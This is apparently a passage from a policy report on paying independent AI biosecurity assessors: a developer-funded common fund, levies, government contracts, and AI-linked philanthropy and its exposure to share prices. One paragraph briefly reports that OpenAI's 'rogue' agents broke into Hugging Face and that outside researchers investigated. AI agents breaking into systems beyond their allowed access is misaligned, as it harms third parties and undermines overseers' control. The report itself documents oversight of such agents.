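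Koivula and Tlaie mainly propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors itself. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum bring together the fund's first members and provide its first money, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund. An independent nonprofit would run the common fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They cite as precedent the Meridian Institute's early management of the AI Safety Fund, although Meridian had announced its own closure eleven weeks before they published.

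Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Capital spending is money for things that last, mainly data centres and chips in this case. Koivula and Tlaie put the top companies' capital spending at between $19 billion and $100 billion:

- 0.05% of $19 billion is $9.5 million.
- 0.05% of $100 billion is $50 million.

From this they estimate a cost of roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, which they say is similar to what large American companies pay for a financial audit.

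The same percentage would now raise far more. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, lists what the four biggest spenders expect to spend this year:

| Company | Capital spending, 2026 | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $110 million |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $98–103 million |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $85 million |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $68–73 million |
| Total | $720–740 billion | $360–370 million |

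These figures cover each company's entire business, including Amazon's warehouses, so they overstate what the companies would owe. Koivula and Tlaie's estimate seems to have the same flaw. But even if only half of the spending counted, the four would owe about $180 million a year, roughly 22 times what METR spent in 2024. Existing assessors couldn't use that much. A rate of 0.005%, a tenth as high, would still raise about $36 million from the four companies' total spending.

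Koivula and Tlaie favor linking the fund to capital spending because it would then grow with the pace of AI development. That makes some sense, since more capable models take longer to test. But the cost of testing depends mostly on how many models there are and how hard it is to find their limits, and a company can double its spending on chips without releasing any more models.

### Developers who rent their computers

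The bigger flaw in the formula is that a strict reading of "capital expenditures" would leave out most of what OpenAI and Anthropic spend on computing power. They rent most of it, and rent is normally an operating cost.

OpenAI expected to spend about $750 billion on cloud services and just over $30 billion on new data centres of its own, according to 金融界's *OpenAI上调云服务支出预测至7500亿美元 计划斥资超300亿美元建数据中心* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Both sums cover several years. At 0.05%, OpenAI would owe about $15 million in total on the data centres, and another $375 million on the cloud services if the fund counted rent as well as construction.

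Under the formula as written, the companies that own the computers would pay instead of the developer that rents them. 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, reports the investment firm Bernstein's figures for OpenAI's contracts: about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon. Microsoft and Amazon would contribute for computers that OpenAI uses. Oracle isn't a leading developer, so its contract, the largest of the three, might not lead to a contribution from anyone.

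Anthropic has a similar arrangement. It gets its computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and spent $5.6 billion on it in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). It will lease even the data centres it describes as its own, with partners providing the buildings and power.

The obvious fix is to charge developers for all the computing power they use, owned or rented, and let cloud companies deduct what they rent to other developers. Without the deduction, the fund would charge Google for building a data centre and Anthropic for using it. Under this rule, Anthropic would owe about $11 million a year at its second-quarter rate of spending.

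The fund would then have to decide when to charge. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. If Anthropic had to pay on signing, it would owe $448 million. If it paid as the bills arrived, the same sum would be spread over as much as two decades.

Forecasts would be a poor basis for the charge because they change quickly. OpenAI's projected compute bill rose by more than 40% between February and July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Bernstein's later estimate, which covers only disclosed contracts up to 2030, is $614 billion. The amount a company paid in the previous year would be a safer basis.

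A charge on revenue would be simpler still. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, so a 0.05% charge would come to about $34 million a year if revenue stayed at that level. Leasing a data centre instead of building one wouldn't reduce the charge. But Meta would pay very little for any model it gave away, even though downloadable models are among the hardest to make safe.

A leading developer could easily afford any of these sums. Anthropic recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge in that quarter just for matching its employees' donations.

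### What the fund wouldn't fix

Even if the fund chose SecureBio to test a model, the developer could refuse to provide a version without safeguards. Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors must have sufficient access, and suggest encrypted analysis and secure test environments to protect the developer's secrets. Those tools would remove some good reasons for refusing, but they wouldn't oblige the developer to agree. Koivula and Tlaie also want sanctions for companies that retaliate against an assessor. In a voluntary fund, the harshest penalty might be expulsion, and an expelled company would no longer have to contribute.

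The fund would also have to decide who counts as a qualified assessor, and no accepted list exists. NTI and Concordia AI have brought together evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States to work on shared methods, with technical input from SecureBio. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* promises a common template for reporting results, which would help a fund compare assessors' work. But the group won't certify evaluations, and it doesn't publish its membership. The fund would probably have to draw up its own list, and a strict one could exclude newcomers, whose entry would make assessors easier to replace.

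The size of the fee also matters, because a fund that paid too little would get shallow tests even from an independent assessor. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government bodies), warns that outside evaluators will often be short of resources and leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough. The Gujarat experiment set a flat fee high enough to cover the work.

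Some ties between assessors and developers don't involve fees. An assessor's employee may own shares from an earlier job at a developer, or hope to work for one later. Koivula and Tlaie list both problems and say that the profession needs its own rules for them.

### A compulsory levy

A legislature could turn the voluntary contribution into a levy. Developers could no longer threaten to stop paying after a report they disliked, and none could gain an advantage over its rivals by staying out. The law could exempt small firms, just as California's SB 53 requires safety frameworks only from developers above a revenue threshold.

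The conditions attached to the payments might be the more useful part. In Gujarat, plants could lose their water and electricity if they refused an audit. If AI developers paid a levy but had no similar duty to provide access, the assessor would be well funded but would still need their permission to test anything before release. The law would also need to explicitly allow the assessor to publish unfavourable findings, except for dangerous biological details and real trade secrets.

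A levy would move some of the pressure into politics. Developers could lobby for a lower rate, and legislators could spend the money on something else. A national levy would also not cover a foreign company whose model people can download anywhere. These are serious weaknesses, but lobbying against a levy is slower and more visible than not rehiring an assessor.

### Government contracts

SecureBio already has some income from governments. As part of the FAR.AI consortium, it won a three-year contract from the European Commission to supply existing tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones, measure how experts perform and build the systems for running the tests. It hasn't published the value of this contract or of its earlier one from CAISI.

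In this arrangement an agency chooses the supplier, and no developer can cancel the contract. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, while in the US, CAISI tested GPT-5.5 because OpenAI agreed. If the Commission is willing to use its power, the supplier under the European contract could evaluate a model without the developer's agreement, which a private funder could not arrange.

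SecureBio may have less say over publication, though. Much of the European work is building tests for the Commission to use, so the Commission will probably decide when to run them and what to tell the public. A government might also keep an alarming biological result secret for security reasons. That would sometimes be right, but outsiders couldn't tell whether details were withheld because they were dangerous or because they were embarrassing.

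Governments also want things from AI besides safety. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It now says it wants to "build trust and support confident adoption". Good tests help with that, because a hospital or ministry needs to know whether a model works before buying it. But a government that has promised economic growth from AI, or has just bought a model for its own staff, may not welcome a report that the model helps people make viruses.

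Public money can also disappear quickly, as health agencies found in 2025. SecureBio's three-year European contract is longer than most project grants in this field, but SecureBio will still have to think about renewal before it ends. Having developers as clients would then be useful for the same reason that having governments as clients is useful now.

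## Could developers' money replace that of departing donors?

Developers' money could probably replace what private donors have withdrawn from biosecurity, but it is far less than the government money the field has lost. The loss of private money has also been smaller than the phrase "departing donors" suggests, and the field's largest donor is giving more than ever. The largest sums linked to developers are mostly promises, credits or money meant for several causes.

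### The sums side by side

The table lists money the field has lost, then money from independent donors, then money linked to developers. "One-off" means that the payer has not committed to repeating the payment.

| Source | Sum | Status | Timing | Share for biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | $160 million | Awarded, partly unpaid | One-off | Some |
| US pandemic-era grants, 2025 | $11 billion | Cut | One-off | Mostly disease response |
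| US mRNA vaccine contracts, 2025 | $766 million | Cancelled | One-off | All |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 so far | Over $150 million | Awarded | Yearly | All |
| MacArthur Foundation to Sentinel | $100 million | Awarded | One-off | All |
| Hewlett Foundation to the University of Virginia | $3.4 million | Awarded | One-off | All |
| OpenAI Foundation to SecureBio | $17.2 million | Awarded | One-off, for about a year | All |
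| OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants | Over $130 million | Not final in mid-2026 | One-off | One of four areas |
| OpenAI Foundation's long-term promise | $25 billion | Pledged | No timetable | Not stated |
| AI Safety Fund, two rounds | About $9.2 million | Awarded | One-off | Some |
| Valthos and Red Queen Bio, first rounds | $45 million from all investors | Invested | One-off | All |
| OpenAI's policy grants | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits | Awarded, partly in kind | One-off | One of 14 projects |
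| OpenAI and Anthropic to the UK lab | Up to £200 million | Pledged, in kind | No period given | All |
| Developers' testing contracts | Not public | Paid for services | Recurring | Some |

Adding up the developers' rows would count some money twice, because the grant to SecureBio may be part of the $130 million, which counts towards the $25 billion. The cash grants that are clearly for biosecurity total roughly $20 million, most of it for SecureBio. That is about 13% of what Coefficient Giving awarded in part of one year.

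If all $130 million were for biosecurity, developer-linked grants would roughly match Coefficient Giving's. The OpenAI Foundation has approved more grants since then, so the total could be higher. But only its $25 billion pledge is on the scale of the federal cuts, and that pledge also covers medicine and several other causes.

### The donor that stayed

Coefficient Giving has already passed the $100 million it expected to direct to biosecurity in 2026. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and to more than $150 million by about September 2026. The increase since 2025 is nearly as large as the minimum the FTX Future Fund had planned to spend on all its causes in its first year.

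Coefficient Giving has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The organization says staff time is the main limit on its work, so a nonprofit may fail to get a grant because grantmakers lack time to consider it, or because its subject is no longer a priority.

In wastewater sequencing, the OpenAI Foundation's money has replaced that of an older donor, Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving still lists advocacy for steady government funding of systems that can detect any pathogen as a project it might support. It could therefore end up paying for a campaign to get governments to monitor sewage while leaving most of the monitoring to other donors.

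The OpenAI Foundation wants to strengthen indoor air cleaning, but it has not publicly announced a grant for far-UVC.

### The Hewlett grant

Some new money comes from donors with no obvious tie to a developer. In September 2026 the Hewlett Foundation, whose wealth comes from the computer company Hewlett-Packard, gave the University of Virginia $3.4 million to study how well AI benchmark scores predict what a person can do with a model. Stephen Turner, who leads the project, says that companies, governments and funders rely largely on those scores when making decisions about biological risk.

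UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a study that will recruit about 150 upper-level undergraduates and first-year graduate students in fields such as biology. The team will randomly assign them to write or troubleshoot laboratory protocols using either a leading AI model or web search. The contractor Signature Science will score each protocol and then try to carry it out without knowing which group wrote it. The experiments will use only harmless organisms and standard cell lines.

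In Active Site's trial, beginners did their own laboratory work, so they could fail because of bad advice or poor technique. In this trial, professionals will do the laboratory work, which should make it easier to judge the advice. But the students already know some biology, and how well a protocol works for a professional is a poor guide to what a beginner could do alone. The two trials are therefore more useful together than separately.

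Turner's colleagues will also test whether they can remove risky knowledge from a model without damaging its useful abilities. Developers would benefit from that too. The donor is independent, but the project relies on Signature Science, which has helped Anthropic develop virology tasks.

### What developers' money doesn't pay for

Coefficient Giving says it wants to fund several kinds of work that developers and their foundations are not publicly known to fund. The OpenAI Foundation has not named most of its biosecurity grantees, so it may already be funding some of this work.

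The clearest gap is advocacy for binding rules. Coefficient Giving has supported Blueprint Biosecurity's separate advocacy arm, and it invites proposals to campaign for enforceable DNA screening laws in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere. No developer-linked grant for such a campaign is public. OpenAI endorsed California's screening law, but endorsing a bill costs much less than paying a nonprofit to campaign for one. OpenAI's grant to NTI pays for legal research, not a campaign for new requirements.

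The law doesn't fully explain the gap. Private foundations in the United States generally can't earmark grants for lobbying, but the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so it has more freedom to fund lobbying.

Developers sometimes pay for criticism. OpenAI covered the costs of SecureBio's critical report on GPT-5.5, and the OpenAI Foundation says it wants to support independent testing. OpenAI also gave one of its 14 policy grants to the Institute for Security and Technology, which has published a critique of OpenAI's plan for federal regulation. But the grant is for developing ways to measure and respond to AI systems that improve themselves, not for writing more critiques.

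No public biosecurity grant from a developer or its foundation pays an outsider to ask whether a developer released a model too early or broke its own safety promises. Coefficient Giving would like to fund something close to this, such as an organisation that would regularly test whether a well-resourced group could get around leading companies' safeguards, including identity checks and access controls. Developers' bounties cover only part of this testing, and the developers set the rules.

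In AI safety, independent donors already pay people who scrutinise developers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI called in two outside organisations, one of which, Redwood Research, had a grant of about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving. According to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Redwood's chief scientist worked with two METR researchers on OpenAI's premises for six days. The researchers still needed OpenAI to give them access, but Redwood didn't need OpenAI's money to keep its staff.

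Developers' money also leaves a gap in nonprofits' core costs, such as accounting and rent, because project grants often cover too little of them. The OpenAI Foundation restricted SecureBio's grant to detection, and the AI Safety Fund's 2024 call was for single projects. Startups have less of this problem because they can usually spend an investor's money on salaries and rent.

The OpenAI Foundation gives unrestricted money to community nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each in its October 2026 round. It let them use AI tools from any company, or none. It hasn't announced a similar grant to a biosecurity organisation.

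Credits and computing power can't pay core costs. Stan points out that the chipmaker Nvidia's recent $250 million pledge to British AI safety research was also in computing power, so the UK AI Biosecurity Lab isn't unusual in this respect.

Little of the developers' money reaches poorer countries. The MacArthur Foundation's $100 million went to an African outbreak network, but no comparable biosecurity grant linked to a developer is public. OpenAI's policy grants include two projects in Brazil, one on how mathematicians can use AI well and the other on organising public hospital records. Anthropic has committed $200 million with the Gates Foundation, some of which may support health work in poorer countries, but there is no sign that it is meant for biosecurity. The closest equivalent is probably OpenAI's free model access for CEPI, whose vaccines could be used anywhere.

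This matters for detection as well as fairness. An outbreak can start anywhere, and a system that samples only American cities will miss one that starts elsewhere until infected people arrive.

### Gifts from people with AI fortunes

Anthropic's staff and founders may soon give far more than the companies do. Their gifts are separate from the companies' funding, because an engineer who donates shares doesn't decide which assessors get to test a model.

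Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. At the IPO price, that would be $112 billion, more than four times the OpenAI Foundation's pledge. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the same valuation. The fund is a company project, separate from the founders' personal giving.

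Most of this money can't be spent yet. Many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' pledge is also voluntary and revocable, as Canelakes reported. Fortune (2026) noted critics' complaint that most signatories of the Giving Pledge, an earlier promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth, had not yet followed through.

Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, has estimated how much new giving AI wealth could produce. She put the combined charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. Giving away 10% of that each year would provide $37 billion, while giving away 5%, roughly what most large American foundations must pay out, would provide $18.5 billion.

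Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, has predicted about $40 billion a year. The Next Web says this essentially restates Ransohoff's estimate, so it adds little independent support. Both figures depend heavily on share prices. Ransohoff thinks the total could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave a larger share, and a fall in valuations would reduce it just as quickly.

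Only about 0.4% of $37 billion would match Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants so far this year. No one has reserved even that much for biosecurity, and charities working on global health and animal welfare hope to attract the same donors. The money could still transform such a small field if a few wealthy employees cared about biosecurity.

These gifts would probably put less pressure on an assessor than a grant from a single developer. If hundreds of people contribute, no single donor can do much damage by stopping. But many donors would still own Anthropic shares when they chose their grantees, so a report that hurt the share price could annoy a lot of them at once.

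Traditional donors also have some ties to AI wealth. Coefficient Giving's money comes from a fortune made at Facebook, now Meta, which develops AI models. Berger told an interviewer that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", though he also said that his organisation compares notes with the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient Giving's ties to AI developers are looser than those of the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a quarter of OpenAI, but a nonprofit funded by all these donors has less varied funding than it appears from their names.

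### What happens if AI shares fall

Having several funders usually protects a nonprofit because the funders run into trouble at different times. Suppose an assessor has three funders, each with a 10% chance of stopping its support in a given year. If their troubles are unrelated, the chance that all three stop in the same year is 1 in 1,000. If they all stop whenever AI shares crash, the chance is 1 in 10.

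An assessor funded by the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic employees and testing fees could be close to the second situation. A crash would shrink the foundation's endowment and the employees' donations. Developers would also find it harder to raise money, and they can cut outside testing more easily than electricity for a data centre.

Anthropic's matching programme adds to this risk, because the match is in shares too. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes the match as a cost to shareholders, who may be less patient with it once they have lost money.

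Autumn 2026 was a mild example of a fall in technology shares. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026). If Anthropic's shares fell by a quarter from the listing price, the value of the founders' pledge would drop from $112 billion to $84 billion.

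OpenAI lowered its target valuation that autumn, but Anthropic's listing still set a record, so the two companies' fortunes don't always move together. No biosecurity funder has publicly said it cut a grant because of the falls. A longer slump would be a better test, since foundations can usually honour existing grants for a while.

The Next Web argues that the budget for scrutinising AI would shrink just as the case for scrutiny became stronger. That is plausible, because a developer short of money has more reason to rush a release or spend less on safeguards. But a slump could also slow the development of new models, which would give assessors more time.

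The argument is stronger for biosecurity defences. Anyone who has already downloaded a capable model can keep using it after its developer's shares collapse, and natural outbreaks are just as likely in a bad year for investors. A city would need its sewage monitoring as much as before, but the people paying for it would have less to give.

Coefficient Giving is encouraging its strongest grantees to expand now, partly so that they can make good use of the money expected from new donors. This is sensible because hiring and planning take time. But if the money comes late or not at all, those grantees will have larger payrolls and may depend on Coefficient Giving more than they do now.

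Donors could remove much of the danger that a stock crash poses to nonprofits by selling their shares while prices are high and providing several years of funding up front. A nonprofit that already has the cash can keep its staff through a crash. SecureBio's Detection division has a grant for only about a year, so it could be asking for more money during one.
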